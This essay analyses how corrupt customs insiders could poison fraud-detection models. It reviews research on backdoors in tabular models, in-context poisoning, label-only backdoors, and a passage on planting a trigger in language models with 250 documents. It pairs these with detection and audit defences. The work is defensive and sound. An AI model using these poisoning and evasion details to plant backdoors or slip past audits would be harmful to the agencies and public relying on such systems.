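Most research on backdoors uses photographs, where the trigger can be a small patch in one corner. Tables leave less room for a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) points out that each column has its own range of values and that a category field can hold only one category at a time. Customs declarations are even more constrained because other records overlap with them. The carrier's manifest lists the packages, the port's scales weigh the container, and the declared value and tariff code determine the duty. A trader who changes one of these fields to include a trigger may owe more tax, need a licence or cause a mismatch that a clerk notices.

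Pleiter and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger on four public datasets. They used three neural networks built on the transformer, the design behind language models, and checked that the results also applied to XGBoost. One kind of trigger was a value 10% beyond a column's normal range. With 3% of the training rows altered, the attack success rate (the share of targeted cases that the model classifies as the attacker wants) was close to 100% in all but one case. The other kind was a combination of three values that were each common but never occurred together in the clean data. Its success rate was also about 100% in most cases, with no more than 3% of rows altered.

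Laporte's rule of selecting any customs declaration with a new feature would catch an out-of-range value but not a new combination of familiar values.

Some backdoors don't need false labels. Pleiter and colleagues put the trigger only into rows that already had the label they wanted, and still got success rates above 90% in most experiments. Severi's *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (2024) applies a similar method to malware detectors, where the altered files had to keep working. One set of tests changed only 17 features that an attacker could control, in 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training set. The customs equivalent would be a trader who sends honest shipments with the trigger in their declarations and waits for honest officers to record "no fraud".

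Scale makes this difficult. In a training set of two million declarations, like Singh and colleagues', 1% is 20,000. A trader who files one declaration a week could never supply that many, and an inspector would struggle to record so many results, but a data engineer could alter them with one program.

### Why two insurance models reacted so differently

In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors on data that resembles an enforcement agency's. Several of the researchers worked for the German insurer Debeka. They trained a neural network and a boosted-tree model on data about health insurance customers to predict how much each customer would claim, and another pair on vehicle claims to predict which were fraudulent.

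In the attack on the health models, adding a single false row to about 11,000 training rows halved the predicted claim for an identical customer. A few more false rows also lowered predictions for customers who shared the chosen pattern (such as a particular disease, city and job) but differed in other ways, while overall error hardly changed.

The vehicle fraud models were much harder to influence. In most tests, it took at least 200 identical false rows in a training set of 12,335 to make the model classify even that exact case as honest. The most successful pattern included a car make that occurred only three times in the training data, and it still needed more than 200 rows to work reliably on varied cases. When the researchers varied the false rows to make them less conspicuous, even 1,000 of them had little effect on the boosted-tree model.

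Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons. The health models were more complex, and the health data had fewer columns, some with rare values that strongly affected the prediction. The vehicle models were also tuned to miss as little fraud as possible. They flagged nearly half of all claims, although only 6% were fraudulent, so an attacker had to overcome a strong tendency to flag claims. Customs models that predict rare fraud from messy records may resemble the vehicle models more than the health models, though an agency that can inspect only 5% of shipments cannot flag half of them.

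The study also shows that a backdoor can closely resemble a false history. Its trigger is a city and a job, which are facts about a person, so only people who fit the pattern can use it without lying. If the trigger is a port and product that one importer always uses, the backdoor is hardly different from a set of false clean results for that importer.

An outsider's attack may also fail because staff, unaware of it, delete duplicate rows before training or drop the column that contains the trigger. Kühlem and colleagues therefore considered the risk from outsiders fairly low, but thought that attacks could be comparatively easy for insiders with access to the models and training data.

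### Stronger results in CatBack

A year later, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek reported much higher success rates in *CatBack* (2025). They tested three neural networks and XGBoost on five datasets, including census records, bank marketing and credit-card fraud. When they altered 1% of the training rows, most success rates were above 90%. On the census data, where 1% was about 260 rows, the rates ranged from 83% to 99%. Accuracy on ordinary cases stayed about the same.

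They also uploaded altered data to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that prepares data and trains a model automatically. With 2% of rows altered, the attack succeeded in 97 to 100% of cases on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning.

The credit-card result looks closest to customs because only 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. The success rate of about 99.9% for making payments look legitimate is weak evidence that the backdoor worked, because the published formula counts every payment with the trigger, and a model with no backdoor would classify nearly all of them as legitimate anyway. The opposite test is more informative. With 1% of rows altered, all four models classified more than 99% of payments with the trigger as fraud. In customs, an insider could use such a backdoor to direct inspections at a rival, but would have to get the trigger into the rival's declarations.

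The attackers in the main experiments could read the entire training set. When Tajalli and colleagues gave them only 10% of it, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% on the three largest datasets but fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank data. An inspector may see even less of the training data, while a data engineer often has access to all of it.

Kühlem and colleagues' attack on the vehicle models failed even with larger shares of false rows than the 1% that was enough for Tajalli and colleagues. The datasets, models and triggers all differed, so no single cause explains the gap. Kühlem and colleagues chose triggers by hand that a real claimant might present. Tajalli and colleagues calculated theirs to be effective and kept each value within its column's range, which doesn't ensure that the values make sense together. For example, a declaration can list a weight and a quantity that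 are each normal but together imply that a shirt weighs 9 kg.

However, automatic checks for unusual rows may miss a trigger. Tajalli and colleagues altered 520 rows of the census data. One standard method flagged the same number of rows as suspicious, but none of them were the altered ones. Choosing 520 at random would have caught about ten. The altered rows apparently looked more ordinary than the real ones, which fits the researchers' aim of keeping them close to common values. They acknowledge that the field has no accepted measure of how noticeable a trigger in a table would be to a person. A customs officer who knows the trade might spot one that the software missed.

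### Models that read their examples at prediction time

An attacker who alters a conventional model's training data has to wait until the agency retrains the model. A tabular foundation model, the newer kind that Nassiri and colleagues tested with false labels, needs no retraining because it reads its labelled examples, called the context, when it makes each prediction. If the context comes directly from a working database, a false row can affect the next prediction.

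In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the effect of changing one row of a model's context, using 30 public datasets and contexts of up to 2,400 rows. For each chosen case, Alparslan replaced one row with an exact copy of that case and gave it the wrong label. This reversed 53% of the previously correct predictions in one model, TabICL, and 65% in another, TabPFN. Three mislabeled copies reversed 94% and 97%, respectively. Copies with the true label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the reversals. Performance on other cases barely changed.

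TabPFN makes it possible to see how this happens, because its answer is a weighted vote. Each row in the context gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that have it. Suppose the model has correctly classified a declaration as fraud, and someone adds a copy labelled "no fraud". In the cases that one copy reversed, the weights were on average as follows:

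- Before the attack, rows with the wrong label had 11% of the vote.
- Afterwards, the copy alone had 31%, and the genuine rows with the same wrong label had 45%.

The copy therefore won the vote partly by making genuine "no fraud" rows count about four times as much as before.

This attack targets a single case and needs no trigger, but the attacker must know every field of the declaration in advance. A trader knows them because it or its broker writes the declaration. An officer who works with that trader and can write to the database could add the row before the declaration arrives and delete it after the goods leave. Unless the agency has saved the context for each prediction, nobody could later reconstruct why the model released the shipment. If the agency instead fixes the context once and reuses it, the attacker must alter it beforehand, as with a training set.

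Exact copies are easy to find with a check for duplicates, which caught every false row in the experiment and flagged only about 2% of ordinary cases. A near copy would escape that check, but Alparslan did not test how well near copies work. If the context already contained a true copy of the case, one false copy never reversed the prediction. Traders who ship the same goods every week may produce many such true copies.

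Conventional models were also vulnerable once they had trained on the false row. One copy reversed 99% of predictions in a random forest, 52% in CatBoost (the method China's customs administration uses) and 2% in logistic regression. Forests had withstood scattered errors well in Khan and Abusaqer's tests. The forest was probably vulnerable here because each tree trains on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time, so one false copy can sway most of the trees for that exact case. A customs model trained on millions of declarations might not react as strongly as these models, which had at most 2,400 rows.

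Nassiri and colleagues used the context to plant a true backdoor, which works on any case with the trigger. Ten altered rows in a context of 2,000 rows of network traffic made both tabular foundation models classify at least 96% of malicious traffic with the trigger as harmless. But the trigger set some columns to ten standard deviations above their average, which even a simple range check should detect. The researchers also tested an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Their method favoured rows close to the opposite class, and it did no systematic damage even when the rows it chose filled 20% of the context. A dishonest data engineer would probably have to falsify records or find a better way of choosing genuine ones.

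None of the customs systems described so far is known to work this way. The possibility is becoming more relevant because some data platforms can now run these models directly on a database table.

### A backdoor made only from labels

Inspectors control labels but usually not the whole declaration, so it matters whether labels alone can create a backdoor. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that they can, at least with photographs. Their attack, FLIP, changed 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in a standard image collection and left every picture as it was, so the trigger never appeared in the training set. Yet the trained model gave the answer the attacker wanted for 99.4% of test pictures that contained the trigger, while its accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 1.8 percentage points. The changed labels pushed training in roughly the direction it would have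 taken if the pictures had contained the trigger.

When Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 1,500 changed labels, its success depended on the trigger. A faint wave pattern across the whole picture worked 99.7% of the time, almost exactly as in the original study, but a small patch in the corner worked only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original.

FLIP shows that someone who can change only labels may still be able to plant a backdoor. Jha and colleagues tested it only on images, and it is weak evidence about inspectors, who cannot choose which cases they label. A vendor is a more plausible attacker. When Jha and colleagues adapted FLIP so that one model labeled the training data for another, the second model acquired the backdoor. An agency that lets a vendor's model label its old declarations would be trusting the vendor not to plant a backdoor this way.

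### When language-model poisoning matters

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained existing models further on smaller datasets. The finding is relevant to an agency that trains a language model on its own inspection reports or case notes, since a few employees could write 250 of those. It provides little evidence about a decision-tree model that scores declarations.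 The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive.

### Changes that need no poisoned data

An insider with access to the system's settings or code can often skip all of this. The simplest way is to raise the threshold. If someone raised it from 0.02 to 0.03, the shirt importer's container, with a score of 0.028, would no longer go to inspection. But all other containers with scores between the two values would also go uninspected, and managers would notice if officers suddenly had less to do.

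An exemption is more precise. Many customs services have lists of trusted traders whose goods they rarely or never inspect, so one more name may look normal. The model can still give the trader a high score, but the system ignores that score. The drawback for the insider is that the beneficiary's name is on the list.

Feature code, the program that calculates the model's inputs from the raw records, offers a less obvious route. Suppose a developer changes it so that it returns an infraction rate of zero for the shirt importer. The new score is

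(0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.008.

That is well below the 0.02 threshold, although every inspection result is true and the weights are unchanged. An auditor could find the change by recalculating the rate from the original records. The developer might then plausibly call it a bug, like the accidental fault in the Nigerian data.

Replacing the model file gives an insider the most freedom. Tajalli and colleagues list changes to the training code and to the finished model's parameters as other ways to create a backdoor. Someone who trains the replacement privately can use as many poisoned rows as necessary, without having to get thousands of false declarations into the official records. Signing model files makes an unauthorised replacement easier to detect, but only if the insider cannot sign the replacement.

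The table compares these routes. It is based on how such systems generally work, since the experiments did not measure effort or traceability.

| Change | What the insider needs | Who can benefit | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "no fraud" results | An inspector's normal access and no technical skill | One trader, and perhaps similar shipments | Scans, seizures or a second inspection |
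| Backdoor through training data | Control of many rows and some machine-learning skill | Anyone who can use the trigger | The altered rows, if the agency keeps each training set |
| False row in a live context | Write access and advance knowledge of the declaration | One declaration | A saved copy of the context |
| Higher threshold | Access to settings | Everyone with a score between the old and new thresholds | The change log and a fall in inspections |
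| Exemption | Access to the list | The named trader or product | The entry itself |
| Altered feature code | Access to the code and programming skill | Whomever the code singles out | Code history, or recalculating the feature |
| Replaced model file | Access to the installed model and skill to build another | Anyone the new model favours | Comparing the file with the approved version |

The corruption cases resemble the direct routes much more than the backdoor experiments. Gerrit G. removed his clients' containers from selection in Rotterdam, and IT staff at Toamasina switched off an automatic message. Neither act required understanding a model. A risk analyst who can add an exemption in a minute has little reason to spend weeks on a backdoor that may fail, especially since a random check or hand-written rule could still select the container.

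A backdoor makes more sense for someone who expects an audit. It doesn't put any trader's name on a list or change the number of inspections, and different traders can use the same trigger. That might appeal to a vendor's developer, or to a foreign intelligence service that wants occasional access for years. If an agency starts reviewing every exemption and threshold change but doesn't check its model files and training data, a backdoor also becomes more attractive to its own analysts.

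## Why a falsely clean record tends to last

The corrupt inspector's 36 false results cut the broker's recorded fraud rate from 20% to 2%. Even if the inspector then retires and all the remaining officers are honest, the broker's record could look clean for years, because the model now releases most of the broker's shipments without inspection, and officers can only find fraud in containers they open.

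### How a low score protects itself

This is the problem of selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised for machine learning in 2017, with bail decisions as their main example. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a court can learn whether a released defendant comes back for trial, but not whether a detained one would have. Verification bias is an older term, from medicine, for a closely related problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease and researchers judge another test's accuracy by those patients alone.

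If an agency retrains its model on inspections that the model itself selected, the gaps in the data follow the model's own mistakes. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, express this loop as a simple rule. In week t, the model selects a set of declarations, Sₜ, which officers inspect and label. The training set for week t is the union of the sets from all earlier weeks:

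Xₜ = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ₋₁.

Under this rule, the training set keeps every record, so the 36 false results affect every later version of the model. It includes only shipments that were inspected, so most of the broker's new frauds are missing from it.

False suspicion is easier to correct than a falsely clean record. Suppose an insider invents frauds for an honest broker, who then has 16 recorded frauds in 200 declarations. That 8% rate exceeds the 5% threshold, so officers inspect the broker's shipments and find nothing. After 120 clean inspections, the rate is down to 16/320, or 5%. The corrupt broker would reach 5% after only 40 honest inspections, which would uncover about eight frauds and raise its rate to 12/240, but its shipments score too low to be selected for inspection.

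Further retraining doesn't guarantee recovery. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on selected cases can end up as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if nobody's behaviour changes. In customs terms, their example has two kinds of shipment, all of them fraudulent. The model has a single adjustable number, so it can raise the score of one kind only by lowering the score of the other. Officers inspect only the rarer kind and find fraud every time, so retraining keeps raising its score and lowering the score of the other kind, which makes up 90% of shipments. The example proves that retraining can fail badly, but real models have far more numbers to adjust, so it doesn't show that they usually fail this way.

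### Customs simulations with and without random checks

Kim and colleagues, several of whom had built the DATE model for Nigeria, simulated the loop with import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. These countries had inspected nearly all imports, which Singh and colleagues describe as rare. The researchers therefore knew the outcome of almost every declaration and could hide the outcomes of those the simulated system didn't select. They started with a month of data and full inspection, lowered the inspection rate by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10%, and retrained DATE every week for the remaining years of data.

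One version of the system always inspected the declarations with the highest fraud scores. The other chose a tenth of its inspections, about 1% of all imports, at random for exploration. The table compares the extra revenue each version collected, as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have brought in. The figures are averages over 13 weeks.

| | Country M | Country N | Country T |
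|---|---|---|---|
| Imports in the data | 0.42 million | 1.93 million | 4.17 million |
| Share fraudulent | 1.6% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| Riskiest cases only | 0.596 | 0.832 | 0.156 |
| One tenth random | 0.615 | 0.840 | 0.567 |

The random checks made little difference in M and N, but in T the system failed without them. Trade in T was changing quickly, and from 2017 a new country became the main source of one group of goods. Without random checks, the system kept selecting the same traders, and its roughly 411,000 inspections covered only 1,392 importers. The same number of inspections with random checks covered nearly ten times as many.

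One importer in T filed 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017. Eight were fraudulent, but the simulated system inspected none of them or the other 51. Exploration then happened to select a fraudulent shipment, and the retrained model caught later frauds by the same importer. The version without exploration never caught this importer.

A falsified history can protect a trader better than no history at all. DATE's risk indicator flags importers with high past fraud rates. An importer with no past inspections presumably has no flag, but if officers find fraud in the first shipment they open, its rate jumps to 100% and the model flags it. The corrupt broker's false results would keep its rate low after such a discovery, since one new fraud would only raise it from 4/200 (2%) to 5/201 (about 2.5%).

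Kim and colleagues also designed a more selective form of exploration, called gATE. It favours declarations with uncertain scores and high expected revenue, avoids picking many similar ones, and switches to random selection if the model is performing badly. Combined with DATE, it captured 0.575 of the achievable revenue in T, hardly more than random exploration did. It also has a weakness where records are false. A declaration with a fraud score of p gets an uncertainty weight of

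1 − 1.8 × |p − 0.5|.

A declaration that scores 0.5 gets a weight of 1, while one from the broker that scores 0.02 gets 0.136. The method therefore tends not to select shipments that the model wrongly scores as safe, whereas a random draw is as likely to select them as any others.

In all these simulations, the system received the outcome on file for each declaration it selected, and the researchers treated that outcome as the truth. The Country T results are therefore evidence that exploration helps when a model is out of date. A model is similarly out of date about a broker whose false record comes from an inspector who has left, but the simulations did not include an inspector who was still falsifying results.

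The best share of inspections to use for exploration also varied. In tests at week 120, it was 1% in M and 30% in T.

### When a selection strategy learns the truth

A selection strategy is consistent if the model's estimates settle on the true values as inspections accumulate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, tested strategies for choosing which insurance claims to investigate. In their main simulation, each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and the true weight of each feature was 1. An insurer who always investigated the claim with the highest score kept choosing claims with both features at 1. The score of such a claim depends only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as the true weights. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on wrong values.

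The researchers instead drew claims at random in proportion to their scores, so that a claim scoring 20% was ten times as likely to be investigated as one scoring 2%. Over 50 runs, these estimates settled around the true weights. Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a strategy is consistent if the investigated claims vary enough to separate the effects of all the features. Formally, the condition is that the average of xxᵀ over the investigated claims, where x is the list of a claim's features, approaches a fixed invertible matrix.

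They also tested Thompson sampling, a standard method that divides claims into groups and favours those that could have the most fraud. It soon learned the high fraud rates but remained poor at estimating the low ones, because it rarely chose groups that looked safe, which is where a falsely clean broker would be.

Results from random selection also have to be weighted correctly. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if scores determine which cases people check, simple estimates can stay wrong however many cases they check. The usual correction weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a shipment that had a 2% chance of inspection counts as 50 shipments. This weighting also magnifies false results, so a bribed officer's false "no fraud" entry for that shipment would count as 50 clean shipments.

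### Random audits in tax

Country T's collapse is not inevitable. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated audit selection with US tax data from 2006 to 2014. Each year the system chose 600 returns to audit, and it learned the results a year later. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted adjustments brought in $43.6 million, at least as much as any other method. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns vary so much that this strategy explored by accident. But the strategy's estimate of the average underpayment among all taxpayers was off by 16.4%. Making a tenth of the audits random cut that error to 6.1%.

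The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) avoids much of the loop with its discriminant function. According to Henderson and colleagues, it estimates the function from randomly selected research audits and doesn't use the results of targeted audits. An auditor who falsely clears a taxpayer in a targeted audit therefore has no effect on the function. However, the research sample has shrunk from about 15,000 returns a year to 4,000 for tax year 2017 and 1,500 for 2020, so each false result in it now matters more. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS had also replaced its traditional random sampling. AI models now sort the returns into groups, and the IRS draws 1,500 at random from these groups, so that every return still has a chance of selection. For 2019 and 2021, it added 2,500 returns likely to need large adjustments.

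Some of the IRS's newer models look for unusual patterns in current returns and are not trained on past audit results. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, recommends using audit results to refine these models. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new official guidance. The change could stop the models from recommending unproductive audits, but it would also let auditors' false results influence them. Corrections could also be slow, because the large-business audits that closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average.

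Random selection also fails if nobody carries out the audits. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* describes an experiment in Senegal in which inspectors chose some of the short audits, an algorithm chose others, and the rest were random. *How To Target Enforcement* (2021) gives the shares as 45%, 45% and 10%. Across the whole audit programme, the algorithm's choices were 17 percentage points less likely to be carried out than the inspectors' choices and did not reduce corruption, according to the World Bank. If inspectors also skip random audits, those cases produce no labels.

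In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) trained targeting models on data from years when Pakistan assigned all its income tax audits at random. Miller and Patacchini helped develop a method for Italian tax data that needs no random audits. Replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the algorithm's choices raised detected evasion by as much as 39%. Both approaches deal with how officials chose the cases, but both still need honest audit results.

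### The broker under a 2% random check

Suppose the customs service randomly inspects 2% of the shipments that its model would release, and 20% of the broker's shipments are still fraudulent. Honest officers who recognise every fraud will record an average of

0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004

frauds per shipment, or one per 250. A broker with 500 shipments a year would be caught about twice a year. Its recorded rate would take much longer to recover, because the 40 inspections needed to reach the 5% threshold would take 2,000 shipments, or four years. Recovery would be faster if the model still selected some of the broker's more suspicious shipments, or if officers responded to the first discovery by inspecting everything the broker sent.

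Correcting the record would take longer if honest officers missed some of the fraud. According to GAO, the US tax agency raises its estimate of underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year to allow for what auditors miss, which implies that even the research audits find only about half. If customs officers also found half, they would record one fraud per 500 of the broker's shipments. The broker's rate would then take 120 inspections, or 12 years, to reach 5%.

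Now suppose that the corrupt inspector has not retired, handles all of the broker's random inspections and still suppresses 90% of the findings. The service will record only one fraud per 2,500 shipments. After m more inspections, the broker's expected fraud rate will be

(4 + 0.02m) / (200 + m) = 0.02,

whatever the value of m. Random selection can correct a stale model, but it cannot correct a corrupt inspector. If the service raised the random inspection rate from 2% to 20%, it would collect false results ten times as fast, and the broker's 2% would rest on more evidence.

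If honest officers handled half of the inspections, the recorded fraud rate in new inspections would be 11%, and the broker would reach the threshold after 100 inspections, or 5,000 shipments. Randomly assigning officers could achieve this, unless someone interferes with the assignment, as happened at Toamasina. Blind re-inspection, a second check by someone who does not know the first officer's identity or finding, could expose the false results directly.

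### What shortens the protection

A customs service can choose to train its model only on recent records. With a twelve-month limit, all 36 false results would be gone a year after the corrupt inspector retired, leaving about ten random inspections, two of which recorded fraud. The model might give so few records limited weight, but a long false history would no longer offset them. Without random checks, the service might have no recent results for the broker. The model would then treat the broker's shipments like similar ones from other brokers, whose fraud rate is 3.7%, and an ordinary-looking shipment would still go uninspected.

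Discarding old data also removes true fraud records, so a smuggler who has been caught could ship honestly for a year and then start smuggling again. It shrinks a training set that may already have too few labels. It does little against an inspector who is still entering false results, because the new ones replace the old.

Wang and Feizi (2023) offer a less drastic method in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. In each period, the agency trains a new model on data from the last n periods, and the latest k models vote on each case. False records entered over a span of d periods can affect at most d + n − 1 of the models. Suppose the periods are months, each model uses two months of data, and 12 models vote. Three months of false results can affect at most four models, and the other eight can outvote them. A year of false results can affect all 12, and the steering at Toamasina lasted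 nearly three years.

Wang and Feizi assume that attackers cannot set the dates of records. This assumption holds for an inspector who can only enter today's result, but not for an administrator who can edit last year's results. Their test used news headlines that all had labels, whereas in customs the unaffected models could recognise the broker as risky only if officers had inspected enough of its shipments in the relevant months.

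If the service finds out which records are false, correcting the database is not enough, because the installed model was already trained on them. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove the influence of particular records without full retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on an image classifier trained with flipped labels. Two preserved the classifier's general performance but left the effect of the false labels almost intact. Decision-tree models are usually quick to retrain, so a customs service has little reason to risk using these methods. It can correct the 36 results, recalculate the broker's risk indicator and train a new model.

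## Finding false records and limiting their effect

The corrupt inspector's 36 false results match the broker's paperwork, and once the customs service has retrained its model, they match the model's scores too. To find the false results, the service needs evidence that neither the inspector nor the broker produced. The most direct kind is blind re-inspection by a second officer.

The first officer must record a result before anyone announces the second check, because an officer who expects one can report honestly just that once. The goods must stay in the port until the second officer has finished. A computer should pick the second officer at random, since a smuggler who knows the name can pay that officer too. At Toamasina, only a few pairs of broker and inspector stood out, so a randomly chosen second officer would usually have had no arrangement with the broker, although colleagues may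 still protect each other.

### How many records to check

If a share q of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − q, and n randomly chosen records are all true with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, that probability has to be 0.05:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

In the broker example, 9,636 of the 10,000 inspected declarations are labeled "no fraud", and 36 of those labels are false. That makes q about 0.37%, so the service would need about 800 checks. If it samples only the broker's 196 cleared declarations, q is 18.4% and 15 checks are enough.

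Almost all of this saving comes from knowing whom to suspect. If there were 50 brokers with 200 declarations each, checking 15 from every broker would take 750 checks. The excess interaction test can narrow the search by pointing to particular pairs of brokers and inspectors.

The formula assumes that the second check always recognises fraud. If it recognises fraud only half the time, q is effectively halved, and the broker's sample rises from 15 to 32. Finding one false record also takes far fewer checks than finding them all. Fifteen checks would find about three of the 36 false records on average, and the service would have to recheck nearly all 196 declarations to find the rest.

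### When the goods have gone

Most of the broker's containers left the port long ago, so nobody can open them again. The service can re-inspect the broker's new shipments, but to check the old ones it needs evidence that is still available after the goods are gone.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighbridge data | The port or terminal operator | More goods, or heavier ones, than the broker declared | False prices, and hidden goods that replace others of the same weight |
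| Archived scans | The scanner, when the container passed through | Undeclared objects or the wrong kind of cargo | False prices and origins |
| Exporters' trade figures | Customs in the exporting country | Values or quantities that shrink on the way | Usually, which particular declaration is false |
| Later audits | Auditors who see the importer's invoices and payments | Undervaluation and unpaid duty | Contraband that never appeared in the accounts |

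The researchers at Toamasina used port weights and exporters' prices to estimate the lost revenue. Such comparisons can cast doubt on a group of declarations more easily than they can prove that one is false. An archived scan is more specific, and it suits blind checking because an analyst can judge a three-year-old image without seeing the original result.

Some false records can be found without evidence about the goods. In the second Rotterdam case, someone used an officer's login to release a container that was still at sea. A program that compared release times with ships' arrival times could have caught the false release the same day.

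This evidence is independent only if different people control it. In the Dutch port case, a hacker's group could manipulate the gate systems after a terminal employee let the group in. A trader who knows that customs compares weights can also load the container to match the declaration.

### False accusations

A failed re-inspection shows that a record is wrong, but not that the officer lied. Suppose an honest inspector misses half of the broker's 40 frauds. That leaves 20 false results among 180 cleared declarations, and a sample of 15 would include at least one about 83% of the time. The corrupt inspector's records would fail the same test 95% of the time, so a failure is only weak evidence of dishonesty. The service would learn more by comparing the inspector's miss rate with colleagues' rates on similar goods.

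When most officers are honest, even a good comparison can flag more honest officers than corrupt ones. Suppose 4 of 400 officers are corrupt, and the comparison flags all four along with 2% of the honest officers. About eight of the twelve officers flagged will be honest. The second officer may also be the one who is wrong, or may have invented a fraud to harm the trader. The service can correct a label as soon as the physical evidence is clear, but it should investigate separately before it punishes anyone.

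### Software that looks for wrong labels

A label audit is a program that searches a training set for labels that look wrong. A common method compares each record with the records most similar to it. With 20 neighbours, a record's suspicion score is

(number of the 20 neighbours with a different label) / 20.

If someone labels a picture of a dog "cat", most of its neighbours should be labelled "dog", so the picture should score close to 1.

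The result depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. Audits of images usually compare features that a neural network calculates from each picture. Dey and Islam tested how much the choice of network matters by applying the same neighbour test to the same labels with features from different networks. They used FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The table shows how well the test ranked false labels above true ones in an attack that mostly relabelled dogs as cats. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

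| Source of the features | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Network trained on the true labels | 0.995 |

The first network had learned to fit the false labels, so it grouped the dogs mislabelled as cats with the real cats, where their labels looked normal. The last row is a control because it uses all the true labels, and anyone who had those would not need an audit.

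Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious images, retrained the model and tested whether the backdoor still worked. Their best method compared each image with the average features of each class, again using the public model. In an attack meant to make the model classify trucks as deer, deleting 6% of the images cut the success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. With dogs and cats, a similar deletion cut it only from 94.7% to 24.3%. SPECTRE, an established defence that searches the poisoned model's own features, deleted 20% of the images and left success rates of 1.0% and 51.3% respectively.

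The difference between the two attacks seems to depend on how many false labels can look plausible. Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel without the new label conflicting with the labels of most neighbouring images. They found none for trucks and deer, but 265 for dogs and cats. Smugglers deliberately make their declarations resemble honest ones, so customs data is probably closer to the dog and cat case.

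Better detection scores did not always produce safer models. Confident Learning, a widely used label-cleaning method, scored 0.959 on dogs and cats, slightly above the averaging method's 0.951. But when each method deleted the same number of images, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the averaging method. Confident Learning had put fewer of the false labels at the top of its list, where images are deleted. The detection score didn't reflect this because it covers the whole list, most of which is easy to rank.

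The averaging method also did badly against an attacker who knew about it. It found 1.4% of the false labels that Dey and Islam had chosen to evade it, while the simpler neighbour test found 58.5% of them. An inspector probably would not know how an agency's audit works, but a data engineer might have written the audit.

### Starting from verified examples

An audit can use a few records that have already been verified to help find false ones. *SAGE* starts with 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed are poisoned. It compares every other training image with these 22 and gives it a poison score, which is the share of the 22 that are poisoned, weighted by their similarity to the image. It deletes any image that scores at least 0.5.

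In tests with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the method found at least 480 on average and removed 1.5 to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. On a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images but still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The program wrongly removed about 200 clean images when its clean examples came from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. A customs service that tried this should therefore verify honest shipments of many kinds of goods, as well as the suspect broker's.

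The 15 re-inspections in the broker example would supply about three confirmed false results and 12 confirmed true ones. But *SAGE* tested only images that an attacker had altered while leaving the labels correct, so it provides no direct evidence about false labels. Its method also depends on the verified examples being correct. *SAGE* cites earlier work in which five other defences that use trusted examples failed when less than 1% of those examples were poisoned. One bribed officer on the re-inspection team might cause that much contamination.

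### Why declarations are harder than photographs

A declaration contains only the trader's own account of the goods, so an honest declaration and a fraudulent one can be identical. Comparing them would not show which label is false.

The public image model in the FLIP study had learned from web pictures much like the ones in the test, and its features could classify the test collection with 96.3% accuracy without further training. Dey and Islam warn that the method may fail on unfamiliar material such as medical scans. A customs service would need equally informative features for shipments that do not come from its officers' labels. Weighbridge readings, scans and exporters' prices are probably the best candidates.

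The neighbour test can also mislead because fraud is rare. Suppose the available features barely distinguish fraudulent shipments from legitimate ones. With an overall fraud rate of about 4%, a correctly labelled fraud will have, on average, less than one other fraud among its 20 nearest neighbours, so the test will give it a very high suspicion score. The broker's false "no fraud" labels will look normal because most of their neighbours will also be labelled "no fraud". If the service deletes the most suspicious labels, it will remove genuine fraud labels and keep the broker's false ones.

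### Estimating each inspector's reliability

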